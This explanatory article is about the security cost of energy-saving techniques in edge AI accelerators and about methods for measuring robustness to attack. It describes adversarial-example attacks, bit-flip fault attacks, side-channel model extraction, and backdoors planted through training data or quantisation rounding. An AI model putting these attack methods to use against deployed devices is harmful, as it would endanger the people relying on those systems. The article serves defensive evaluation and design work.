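# The security cost of energy-efficient edge AI accelerators

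## How edge accelerators save energy and what can be attacked

An edge AI accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that runs neural networks with little energy inside the device that gathers the data, such as a camera, phone, car or heart monitor. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by training on examples. Training usually happens on large servers, and the edge device only applies the trained network to new inputs, which is called inference. Google's Edge TPU and the Apple Neural Engine are two well-known accelerators. *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) reports that Apple's is in over a billion devices.

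Engineers reduce the energy these chips use by storing the weights with fewer bits, removing some of them, multiplying approximately, lowering the voltage or skipping steps in the calculation. Each of these changes can also make it easier, or sometimes harder, for an attacker to fool the network, corrupt it or copy it. Designers therefore need to measure both how much energy each change saves and how much it weakens or strengthens security under a given attack.

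### One image through the chip

A camera at a gate might use a neural network to sort each picture into person, vehicle, animal or nothing. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at every pixel. The Edge TPU is a good example of a chip for this task because Boroumand, Ghose and colleagues (2021) measured it with 24 of Google's own networks in *Google Neural Network Models for Edge Devices*. It has a square array of 64 by 64 arithmetic units and two blocks of on-chip memory, one for weights and one for activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. This on-chip memory, called SRAM, is quick to read but bulky. The two blocks fill 79.4% of the chip's area, yet the one for weights holds only 4 MB. Whatever does not fit stays in DRAM, a separate and much larger memory chip.

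The picture goes into the activation memory, and the first layer's weights move from DRAM to the weight memory and then into the array. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, slides a small grid of weights across the picture. At each position, the array multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds the product to a running total. Each multiplication and its addition make up one multiply-accumulate, or MAC. The layer then applies a simple function to each total, often one that replaces negative values with zero, and the results become the next layer's input. The last layer produces four scores, and the highest determines the label.

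How often the chip reuses each weight has a large effect on energy. Early convolutional layers apply a small set of weights across a large image. Boroumand and colleagues found that such layers had 1 to 100 kB of weights, performed 780 to 20,000 operations per byte of weights, and kept 82% of the array busy. A fully connected layer, common near the end of a network, uses each weight only once. These layers had up to 18 MB of weights, and only 0.3% of the array was in use while it waited for DRAM.

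Designers also build reuse into the array itself. In a systolic array, used in Google's TPUs, each unit passes its number to its neighbour, so one memory read feeds many units. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, reports that the 256-by-256 array in the first data-centre TPU achieved more than hundredfold reuse and cut overhead energy per calculation more than tenfold.

### Where the energy goes

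Energy at this scale is measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. In a 45-nanometre process, a long-superseded manufacturing generation, an 8-bit addition takes 0.03 pJ, according to Jouppi, who cites a 2014 lecture by the engineer Mark Horowitz. In the same process, fetching a 64-bit word from DRAM takes about 200 times as much energy as fetching it from a small 8 kB SRAM, as *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) reports. For current LPDDR5 and DDR5 DRAM, *Tessera* (2026) gives about 15 pJ per bit, or 120 pJ per byte. Fetching one byte from DRAM therefore takes as much energy as about 4,000 of those 8-bit additions. The ratio on a current chip is probably higher, since arithmetic now takes less energy. This gap is why accelerators use a hierarchy of small memories close to the arithmetic units, which *Efficient Processing of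 Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes as the standard remedy.

Measurements of whole chips mostly agree. The Edge TPU used an average of 50.3% of its energy on off-chip memory accesses across the 24 Google networks. The share was about three quarters for the recurrent networks that handle speech and text, which almost never reuse their weights.

Data movement does not always dominate, though. Bryngelson measured the Neural Engine of an Apple M5 Pro and fitted a simple formula for the energy of one operation on 16-bit numbers:

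energy per operation = 1.16 pJ + 16.5 pJ / *I*

Here *I* is the number of operations per byte of weights the chip reads. With no reuse (*I* = 1), an operation uses 17.7 pJ, 93% of it to move data. At *I* = 1,000, well within the range of an early convolutional layer, it uses 1.18 pJ, about 1% of it for movement. Movement accounts for half the energy at roughly 14 operations per byte. The 16.5 pJ excludes the DRAM chip's own consumption, which Bryngelson measured at only 4 to 5% of the whole package's power on a convolution. Reducing memory traffic may therefore save little energy in a gate camera that runs mostly convolutions, but a lot in a device that generates text. *LLMET* (2026) modelled text generation with a one-billion-weight Llama model, stored at 4 bits per weight, on an accelerator in the class of Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX. DRAM reads dominated the energy use at small cache sizes,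 and they nearly vanished only when the on-chip memory reached 512 MB to 1 GB and could hold the whole model.

On-chip memory limits and the fixed energy overhead of each call also complicate any claimed saving. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks on Edge TPU* (2021), a network with a steadily wider first layer ran from on-chip memory until that layer reached 8,100 nodes, when the chip began streaming weights from outside. Compressing a network enough to bring it back under such a limit can save more energy than the reduction in bytes would suggest. On Bryngelson's machine, each call to the Neural Engine had a fixed overhead of about 681 microjoules. A network of 100 million MACs, or 200 million operations, needs about 232 microjoules of arithmetic at 1.16 pJ per operation. Halving the arithmetic energy would then save about 13% of the total, and a smaller share once the weights are counted,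 so a percentage saving for the multipliers alone does not predict the effect on battery life.

### Five ways of saving

Quantisation, which means using fewer bits per number, saves energy in almost every part of an accelerator. A network that uses 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers moves a quarter of the bytes and needs much smaller multipliers. The drawback is that rounding shifts nearly every weight a little.

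Pruning removes weights from the network. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, leaving a smaller network that any chip can run faster. Unstructured pruning removes the individual weights that matter least. It can usually remove more weights than structured pruning, but the scattered zeros it leaves save arithmetic only on hardware that can skip them.

Inexact arithmetic simplifies the circuit without changing the network's size. An approximate multiplier omits some of the logic of an exact one, so it gives slightly wrong products for some pairs of inputs. The circuit's design determines these errors, so the same pair of inputs always produces the same error.

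Errors from low voltage are less orderly. The energy used to switch a circuit falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so lowering the supply voltage by 10% saves about 19% of that energy. As the voltage drops, memory cells usually fail first, returning a 1 after the chip wrote a 0, or the reverse. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) reports counts of these failures in 32 SRAM blocks of a 14-nanometre accelerator as the supply voltage fell. Which cells fail depends on small manufacturing variations, so two chips of the same design fail in different places.

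The last saving comes from skipping work. The accelerator can leave out multiplications by zero, or stop after an early layer if one score is already much higher than the others. An image of an empty driveway then takes less time and energy to process than an image of a crowded one.

### What can go wrong, on one camera

The US standards agency NIST classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). An assessor of edge accelerators needs only a few terms from this taxonomy, plus some from hardware engineering.

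An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that the network makes a mistake. At the gate, noise too faint for a guard to notice changes the label on a picture of a person from "person" to "nothing".

Researchers mostly use one of two measures to set the limit. Let δᵢ be the change to the *i*-th number in the picture, with all the numbers scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ size of the alteration is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 size is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). A robustness figure means little without the measure and limit used, because different limits can allow very different changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a common choice in research, allows every colour value at every pixel of the gate picture to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. If all of them move that far, the ℓ2 size is about 12. An ℓ2 limit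 of 0.5 allows an attacker to move one value through half its range, or all 150,528 values by a third of a step, which is less than an 8-bit image can record.

A fault is a permanent or transient hardware error. If one of the array's 4,096 units has an output bit stuck at 1, it corrupts part of the calculation for every picture, whereas a stray particle that disturbs the unit once affects only one picture. *The Fault in Our Chips* (Kundu, Das and colleagues, 2025) lists voltage fluctuations, radiation, ageing and manufacturing defects among the natural causes, and notes that deliberate faults blur the line between reliability and security. Energy management can give attackers a way to cause such faults. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) cites two older attacks, CLKSCREW (2017) and Plundervolt (2020), in which researchers used a processor's own power-management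 controls to cause faults inside its protected area.

A bit flip is the fault that matters most for stored weights. Suppose one of the camera's 8-bit weights is 5, or 00000101 in binary. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 4, which almost certainly leaves the label the same, but flipping the first bit changes it to −123. Low voltage flips bits at random, whereas an attacker who knows the network can pick the few that do the most damage.

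A backdoor is planted behaviour that a trigger activates. A camera with a backdoor can pass every acceptance test yet label anyone who wears a certain badge as "nothing". An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training pictures or the finished network, and some backdoors stay dormant until the manufacturer compresses the network for the device.

A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power, electromagnetic emission or memory traffic. If the gate camera skips work on empty scenes, someone with a meter on its power cable can tell when people come and go without seeing a picture. Oesch and colleagues point out that the same kind of measurement, with better equipment, can recover the model's weights.

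### Why the edge is more exposed than a server

Local inference closes one route of attack because the pictures stay in the camera. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists reduced exposure to network attacks among the benefits of local inference. But the camera hangs where people can reach it, and *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes devices in the field as "nearly impossible to fully physically secure". Someone who unscrews the camera from the gate can read its storage, try its debug connections and measure its power draw for as long as they like. They can also briefly disturb its power supply to get past software protections.

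The theft of a network from one device seldom affects only that device. If every camera in a model line carries the same network, an attacker can use the stolen copy to prepare adversarial examples at home, then use them at other gates. Oesch and colleagues suggest giving each device a somewhat different network, but they treat the benefit as an open question because adversarial examples often work across separately trained networks.

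Protection also uses some of the limited energy and chip area that the neural network needs. One strong defence against side channels is masking, which splits each secret value into random parts so that no single measurement reveals it. Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural-network designs whose product of area and delay was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the unprotected version, an increase that would cancel most of an efficient design's gains. For microcontrollers, the smallest class of device, *TinyML Security* (2024) judged the most robust countermeasures to side-channel and fault attacks too resource-intensive.

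Some protections use little extra energy if the designer plans for them. *Tessera* compares two ways of keeping weights encrypted in DRAM. Encrypting whole memory pages makes the chip read five times as much data as it needs, at a projected 28.0 millijoules per inference. These unneeded reads account for nearly all of the scheme's extra energy use. Encrypting much smaller pieces lowers the energy to 5.6 millijoules, and the cipher circuit adds only 0.19 millijoules.

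A server operator can replace a weak model in an afternoon, but a device in the field may be offline for long stretches, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues name heavier maintenance as a drawback of edge deployment. Revoking a stolen camera's credentials cuts it off from future updates but does not recover the weights stored on it. No update can replace a multiplier in silicon, so when an attack is published three years after the sale, the device may well still use the same arithmetic and the same model.

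Researchers have not studied these risks evenly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works on on-device inference from 2019 to 2025. About half of the defences addressed model theft, compared with only a quarter of the attack papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but the review found no defence papers on them. Many defences against adversarial examples exist for neural networks in general, so the gap is specific to on-device research.

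### The 2021 framework

Researchers first studied energy use, hardware faults and attacks separately. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI* (Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues, 2021) proposed addressing them together in a cross-layer framework, which spans the system from the network down to the circuits. The goal was a device that is fast, uses little energy, and still gives correct output under hardware faults and attacks. The framework's steps run from training the network to using it in the field. The efficiency, reliability and hardware-security steps each include a check that the new techniques keep the design within its limits.

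The paper reports a separate experiment for each technique, with its own network and its own threat. Choosing approximate multipliers layer by layer cut energy by 28%. Clipping abnormally large activations improved the accuracy of VGG-16, an image network, by 68.92% on average at a fault rate of one in 100,000, compared with no protection. Rounding the input pixels to fewer levels raised accuracy on attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 10 to 50%. Shafique and colleagues did not combine the techniques in one device and measure energy, fault tolerance and resistance to attack together. Their results therefore do not show whether pixel rounding still helps when the multipliers are approximate, or whether a heavily pruned network tolerates faults as well as the full one.

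A year later, several of the same researchers returned to the plan in *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems* (Dave, Marchisio and colleagues, 2022). They argued that designers should consider reliability and security from the start, alongside speed and energy, but acknowledged that it "remains unclear" how to fit security techniques into a framework that also pursues the other goals.

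## Stating the threat and measuring the security cost

A designer should decide who the attacker is before optimising anything, because afterwards it is tempting to choose an attack that the finished chip happens to survive. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define this threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, a claim of security is often impossible to falsify. A maker could call the gate camera "secure" because no printed jacket makes it label a person "nothing", or because nobody who buys a second camera can copy its network, but the two claims need different tests.

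### Four attackers and their measures

| Attacker | Can see | Can change | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who controls the input | The device's decisions | The scene or file that the network receives | Robust accuracy |
| Program sharing the memory | Timing and memory activity | Bits in neighbouring rows of vulnerable DRAM | Number of flips to failure |
| Holder of the device | Power draw, emissions, memory traffic, often the stored files | Voltage, clock, temperature, memory contents | Information recovered about the model; error at a given bit error rate |
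| Supplier of the model | Training data and original weights | Both, before delivery | Backdoor success rate |

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit.

To measure error at a given bit error rate, the assessor flips each stored bit with the same small probability and averages the network's error over many random patterns of flips. At a rate of one in 10,000, a full 4 MB weight memory like the Edge TPU's would contain about 3,400 wrong bits. The number of flips to failure is the size of the smallest known set of deliberately chosen flips that pushes accuracy below a stated level. A better search may find a smaller one.

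Backdoor success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label. For a compression-activated backdoor, the assessor needs this figure before and after compression. Information recovered after a stated number of measurements can mean either the share of weights an attacker reads correctly or how often a stolen copy's outputs match the original's.

The person at the gate may know a great deal about the deployed network, even though they look like the weakest of the four attackers. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to extract a model from a device: unpack it from an app, read it from memory while it runs, infer it from side channels, or train a copy on the device's answers. It cites a 2019 survey in which researchers extracted 211 neural networks from 16,500 Android apps. Developers had obfuscated only 39.2% of those networks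 and encrypted 19.2%. White-box access, meaning full knowledge of the deployed network, is therefore the sensible default assumption when measuring robust accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues reach the same default from Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that says to assume the attacker knows the design. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A new random number for each picture qualifies, but the error pattern of an approximate multiplier does not, since it is fixed in silicon. Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) point out in *DNNShield* that an attacker could reproduce such errors.

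### White-box and transfer attacks

A white-box attack on an image network borrows its mathematics from training. Training calculates a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each colour value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack under an ℓ∞ limit ε, repeats one step many times:

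next picture = clip(current picture + α × sign(gradient))

Here α is the step size, and clipping keeps each value within ε of its original. The search can miss adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

A transfer attack needs no gradients from the target. The attacker prepares the picture on a substitute network and then tries it on the device. For an edge device, the obvious substitute is the full-precision network that the manufacturer compressed. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, 2025) tested adversarial patches, which are visible patterns and so closer than faint noise to what a person at a gate could carry. The patches transferred across quantised networks and succeeded over 70% of the time even at 2 bits.

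A test that uses only transferred adversarial examples that barely fool the original network will overestimate the optimised network's robustness. Samavatian and colleagues rebuilt two hardware defences, one with approximate multipliers and one that switches between precisions. Both were fairly accurate on examples that the original network misclassified with low or medium confidence, but their accuracy fell below 20% as that confidence rose.

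### Why cheap arithmetic hides weaknesses

Suppose a layer rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1. Raising an input from 0.31 to 0.32 has no effect because both round to 0.3, and the calculated derivative is zero. Raising it to 0.36 changes the rounded value to 0.4, so the network still responds to its input, but the derivative does not reflect these jumps. With zero derivatives, PGD leaves the picture unchanged, and the assessor records a correct classification.

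This is gradient masking, in which the network looks robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) calls the result a false sense of security, because a transfer attack from a smooth, full-precision model bypasses the masking.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary at random, and gradients that vanish or explode. Energy-saving hardware can plausibly produce all of these. Rounding removes the derivative, an approximate multiplier can make it wrong, and bit errors that change from run to run make it noisy.

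In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) attacked VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The full-precision network kept 0.04% accuracy, while a version with 1-bit weights and activations kept 78.01%. Vanishing gradients explain this result. The gradients vanished partly because the binary network was extremely confident. The gradient contains a factor equal to the gap between the network's output probabilities and the correct answer, and in the binary network that gap was often almost zero.

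Suppose a network choosing between two labels gives them final scores of 40 and 0. The probability of the higher-scoring label is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴⁰), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The gap between that probability and 1 is then zero, and so is the gradient. Multiplying both scores by 0.1 gives 4 and 0, which lowers the probability to 0.982 and leaves a usable gap of 0.018. The higher-scoring label stays the same, so the network's decisions don't change. When Gupta and Ajanthan added a scaling factor of this kind to PGD, the binary network's accuracy fell from 78.01% to 0.02% or less, which shows that the network was easy to fool even though the unscaled attack had mostly failed.

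An assessor cannot predict masking from bit width alone. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) reports masking when the activations were quantised, but no apparent robustness when only the weights were. But Gupta and Ajanthan found masking in networks with 1-bit weights and unquantised activations. They found none in binary networks for the much larger ImageNet image collection, whose first and last layers stayed in floating point.

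### Checks that expose masking

The main remedy is an adaptive attack, which the assessor designs for the particular device. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used such attacks to defeat thirteen published defences, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. One defence, EMPIR, took a majority vote among a full-precision network and two low-precision ones. The EMPIR paper reported 13.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, ran 100 steps of PGD against the average, and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at less than a third of that limit.

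When a step such as rounding has no useful derivative, the assessor can supply a substitute gradient. The attack rounds exactly in the forward pass, then calculates the gradient as if the output equalled the input, with a derivative of 1. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Using substitute gradients and related techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also found that using the smooth substitute in the forward pass as well could make the attack far weaker or useless. The forward pass of an attack on an accelerator should therefore reproduce the chip's own arithmetic, including its errors.

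Gradient-free attacks estimate a good direction by trying small changes to the input and watching the output. They use less information than a white-box attack and should do worse, so it is a warning sign of gradient masking when they do better. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization*, a gradient-free attack beat a gradient-based one on fully binarised networks. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports a similar sign in a network that quantised its activations with a tanh function. The network was more accurate under a white-box attack than under an attack prepared on a separate network. Both the masking and the apparent gain in robustness disappeared with a different activation function.

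Gradient-free attacks fit within a white-box threat model, despite occasional objections from designers, because anyone who can calculate a gradient can also choose not to use it (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024). The main obstacle is time, since these attacks can need over 100,000 queries per image, according to Carlini and colleagues. On a camera that processes 100 images a second, attacking one image would take 17 minutes and attacking a thousand would take more than eleven days, so most of this work has to run in software on a faster machine.

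Another check is to raise the limit. The attack should then succeed more often, and eventually every time. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can beat random guessing. *Defending with Errors* (2022), a study of approximate multipliers, reports 80 to 85% accuracy on handwritten digits at that limit, which means the attacks were failing. Passing this check proves little, however. Gupta and Ajanthan saw nothing unusual when they raised the limit in attacks on a binary network, but other tests showed that its gradients were masked.

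An attack can also fail because it stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, with a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, and increasing the iterations from 10 to 250 reduced it to 10%. Making three attempts per picture lowered it to 7%, and repeated runs of a different attack reduced it to zero. Doubling the iterations until the result stops changing is an easy way to catch this problem.

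No set of checks can certify that masking is absent. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to the common practice of treating five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The paper's best AI agent broke 21% of a set of real defences without human help. Agents have become much more capable since, so a designer should not assume that attackers lack the expertise to adapt.

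### Calculating the security cost

The security cost of an optimisation is the loss in a stated security measure between a reference device and its energy-optimised version, under the same threat. The figures in this example are invented:

| Device | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 92% | 48% |
| Optimised | 91% | 41% |
| Loss | 1 point | 7 points |

A designer who checked only clean accuracy would see a loss of 1 point and miss a security cost of 7.

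Two devices face the same threat when the attacker, limit and effort are the same. The altered pictures can differ, because each device needs an attack adapted to it. A picture should count as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose 45% of pictures survive a gradient attack on the optimised device and 44% survive a gradient-free attack. If the two attacks succeed on partly different pictures, the share that survives both might be 41%, which is the figure to report. Masking can even make a security loss look like a gain. If the assessor had used only a single unadapted attack that 60% of pictures survived on the optimised device, the calculation would have shown a 12-point gain.

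Chance also affects the result. With 1,000 independent test images for each device, the standard error of the difference in robust accuracy is

√(0.48 × 0.52/1000 + 0.41 × 0.59/1000) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the security cost therefore runs from about 2.7 to 11.3 points.

Testing both devices on the same 1,000 images gives a sharper answer. Some pictures are easy or hard for both devices, and these cancel out when the assessor compares the results image by image. Suppose both devices withstand the attacks on 370 images and both fail on 480. The reference alone withstands them on 110, and the optimised device alone on 40. The scores are still 48% and 41%, but only the 150 disagreements carry information about the difference. The standard error becomes

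√(110 + 40 − 70²/1000)/1000 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points, and the interval narrows to between 4.6 and 9.4. With separate images, the same precision would take about 3,400 per device.

Neither interval covers variation between training runs or between chips. *QShield* (2026), which tested networks that combine quantum and ordinary computing, states the same limitation. It ran each attack once per model, and its interval of at most ±1.32 points reflects only test-set sampling. If the optimisation involves retraining, an assessor should repeat the comparison over several training runs. For low-voltage designs, the assessor should also repeat it on several chips.

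The same subtraction works for the other measures once the assessor has decided whether a higher or lower value is worse. If failure takes 20 chosen bit flips on the reference device and 8 on the optimised one, the security cost is 12 flips. The assessor can't meaningfully add 12 flips to 7 points of robust accuracy, so the assessment needs a separate line for each threat.

### Simulation, emulation and the real chip

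A software simulation reproduces the chip's arithmetic on an ordinary computer. It is well suited to developing attacks on the input because it provides gradients and can process thousands of images. It can also flip simulated bits, but the designer has to supply the error rate and pattern. Simulating every logic gate is very slow. For an 8-bit approximate multiplier, a table of all 65,536 possible products gives the same answers much faster. An assessor with a slow simulator may give up before a real attacker would. *QShield* reports that simulating the quantum circuit made most attacks ten to a hundred times slower to prepare. With an equivalent formula, computing a gradient took between 1.4 and 2.0 times as long as for an ordinary network, and the paper concludes that the slowness had never made the system more robust.

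Engineers can also simulate a circuit design before manufacture to look for information leaks through power use and other weak points. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that estimate a chip's power profile and others that formally check whether it is vulnerable to faults. Finding a flaw then can avoid an expensive redesign. But the methods scale poorly, and the fault-checking tools may miss fault-injection methods that their rules do not describe.

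Emulation runs the chip's logic on a reprogrammable chip called an FPGA. This is much faster than simulating the gates and reproduces the chip's digital behaviour exactly, including timing in clock cycles. Samavatian and colleagues used an FPGA prototype to measure the overhead of their defence, which added less than 2.65% to the area and less than 5.1% to the power. But an FPGA has different transistors and wiring from the final chip, so the FPGA's power trace and low-voltage failures don't reliably predict the final chip's.

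Engineers need the real chip to measure how much it leaks and find which of its memory cells fail. It runs at full speed, but they can observe little of what happens inside it, and it supplies no gradients. For attacks on the input, the practical approach is to prepare the pictures in simulation, replay them on the chip and compare the labels one by one. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) found 95 to 98% agreement between simulated and real 8-bit networks that decode brain signals. But disagreement on 5% of inputs is large compared with a security cost of 7 points, so the final figure should come from the chip.

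Buyers will find it hard to compare such figures between manufacturers. Islam and colleagues found no standard platform for testing the security of AI accelerators and report that most research has focused on graphics processors.

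## Choosing the numerical precision

Some accelerators limit the choice of precision because they run only quantised networks. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon among them. A designer who uses such a chip still has to decide how to convert the network. On a more flexible chip, the designer also chooses whether to use 8 bits or fewer.

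### Rounding one weight and one activation

Uniform quantisation replaces each number *x* with an integer *q* on an evenly spaced grid:

*q* = clip(round(*x* / *s*), *q*min, *q*max)

The scale *s* is the distance between neighbouring grid points, and the chip effectively uses the value *s* × *q*. Clipping moves any number beyond the ends of the grid to the nearest end. Some formats also add an offset so the grid need not be centred on zero.

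Suppose the largest weight in a layer has a magnitude of 0.889 and the activations range from 0 to 6. With 8 bits, the weights map to integers from −127 to 127, which gives a scale of 0.889/127 = 0.007. The activations are never negative, so they map to integers from 0 to 255, with a scale of 6/255. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7 for weights and from 0 to 15 for activations, and the scales grow to 0.127 and 0.4.

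| | Exact | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 43 × 0.007 = 0.301 | 2 × 0.127 = 0.254 |
| Activation | 1.3 | 55 × 6/255 = 1.294 | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Product | 0.390 | 0.3895 | 0.305 |

Rounding makes the product wrong by about 0.1% at 8 bits and 22% at 4 bits. The array multiplies only the integers (43 × 55 = 2,365), and the chip applies the scales once, after adding up many products. An activation of 6.8 would become 6 at either precision, because the range ends there. Widening the range would preserve it, but the larger scale would make all other activations less precise. It would also make each flipped memory bit more harmful, which matters at low voltage.

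### Converting the network before or after training

In post-training quantisation, an engineer runs sample inputs through a finished network to find the range of each layer's activations, then sets the scales and rounds the weights. Quantisation-aware training rounds during training, so the weights can adapt to it. Its backward pass uses the same substitute gradient for rounding as an adaptive attack does.

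At 8 bits, post-training quantisation, the quicker method, is often good enough. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, used it to convert three networks for microcontrollers. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.3% to 91.0% at detecting people, and did not fall at recognising coffee-plant diseases. In a harder case that Guesmi reports, accuracy was 79.3% at full precision, 74.9% with quantisation-aware training and 71.8% with post-training quantisation. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) shows that the choice of rounding can plant a backdoor, so whoever does the conversion needs to be trustworthy.

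The memory saving is easy to predict. Five million weights take 20 MB at 32 bits, 5 MB at 8 bits and 2.5 MB at 4 bits, so only the 4-bit version would fit in a 4 MB weight memory. Mixed precisions can save more memory than a plain 8-bit format. Shafique and colleagues cite a 6.2-fold memory reduction for a capsule network, a type of image classifier, with a 0.15% loss of accuracy.

Reducing the bit width can lower or raise the energy used per inference, depending on the network. Rehman and Shafique ran two small networks on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano at 32 bits and then in a mode that prioritized 8-bit precision. In the second mode, ShallowConvNet took 26% less time and the module drew 21% less power, so each inference used about 42% less energy. EEGNet took 2.09 times as long at 2% more power, which more than doubled its energy per inference. One of its layers had stayed at 32 bits, and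 the chip spent extra time converting numbers between formats.

### How rounding changes an adversarial example

The worked example rounds 4-bit activations to the nearest multiple of 0.4, so the rounding thresholds are at 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and so on. Suppose an attacker's change to the picture raises an activation from 1.3 to 1.35. Both values round to 1.2, so the change disappears. But if the activation had been 1.38, the same increase would have raised it to 1.43. Since 1.38 rounds to 1.2 and 1.43 rounds to 1.6, a change of 0.05 becomes a change of 0.4, eight times as large.

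If activations were spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, about one in eight changes of 0.05 would cross a threshold. Rounding would enlarge that change eightfold and erase the other seven, so the average change would stay the same. Rounding therefore offers no inherent protection, and a white-box attacker can target activations close to a threshold.

Changes also tend to grow as they pass through the layers. A change of 0.05 that grew by 20% in each layer would exceed 0.2, half the distance between grid points, after eight layers. A change that large can make even a value that started exactly on a grid point round to a different one.

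*Defensive Quantization* compared clean and attacked versions of 128 CIFAR-10 pictures after the first layer of an image network, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding brought the two versions closer together only when the attacker could change each colour value by no more than about 3 of its 255 steps. With larger changes, rounding pushed them further apart.

The same work then attacked whole networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step as large as the limit allows, here 8/255:

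| Bits per activation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% |

At 5 bits, clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, but the security cost was 9.1.

### The early claim that quantisation defends

Researchers around 2018 hoped to keep the erasing effect without the enlarging one. Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *QuSecNets*, rounded the pixels themselves, before any layer could enlarge the attacker's change. They replaced each pixel value *x* with

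*y* = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ 1/(1 + e^(−*z*(*x* − *t*ₖ)))

which is a smooth staircase with *n* levels. The thresholds *t*ₖ set the positions of the *n* − 1 steps, and *z* sets their steepness. In one version the thresholds were fixed, and in the other the network learned them during training. The reported gains in accuracy on attacked pictures were 50 to 96% for handwritten digits and 10 to 50% for CIFAR-10. The best-known result is for digits under a white-box FGSM attack, where fixed thresholds raised accuracy from 1.48% to 97.51%.

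Part of that result is probably real. With one threshold at 0.5, a black pixel that an attacker brightens by 0.3 still rounds to black, and most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white. Photographs have many pixels close to a threshold, and the method did not do well on CIFAR-10 under the same white-box attack. Khalid and colleagues attribute this to the CIFAR-10 images' sensitivity to rounding.

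Gradient masking may account for some of the rest. The fixed version used *z* = 50, so a white pixel gives 1/(1 + e⁻²⁵), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The calculated derivative is then zero, and FGSM cannot darken the pixel. The other two attacks in the evaluation also used gradients, so neither was a good check for masking. An assessor today would repeat the test with a substitute gradient for the staircase function.

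*Defensive Quantization* took a different route and tried to stop the growth from layer to layer. It added a penalty to the training loss:

(β/2) × Σ ‖*W*ᵀ*W* − *I*‖²

Here *W* is a layer's weight matrix, *I* is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. If *W*ᵀ*W* equals *I*, the layer preserves the length of any change that passes through it. The whole network magnifies a change by at most the product of the layers' growth factors, so if every factor is at or below 1, the total is too.

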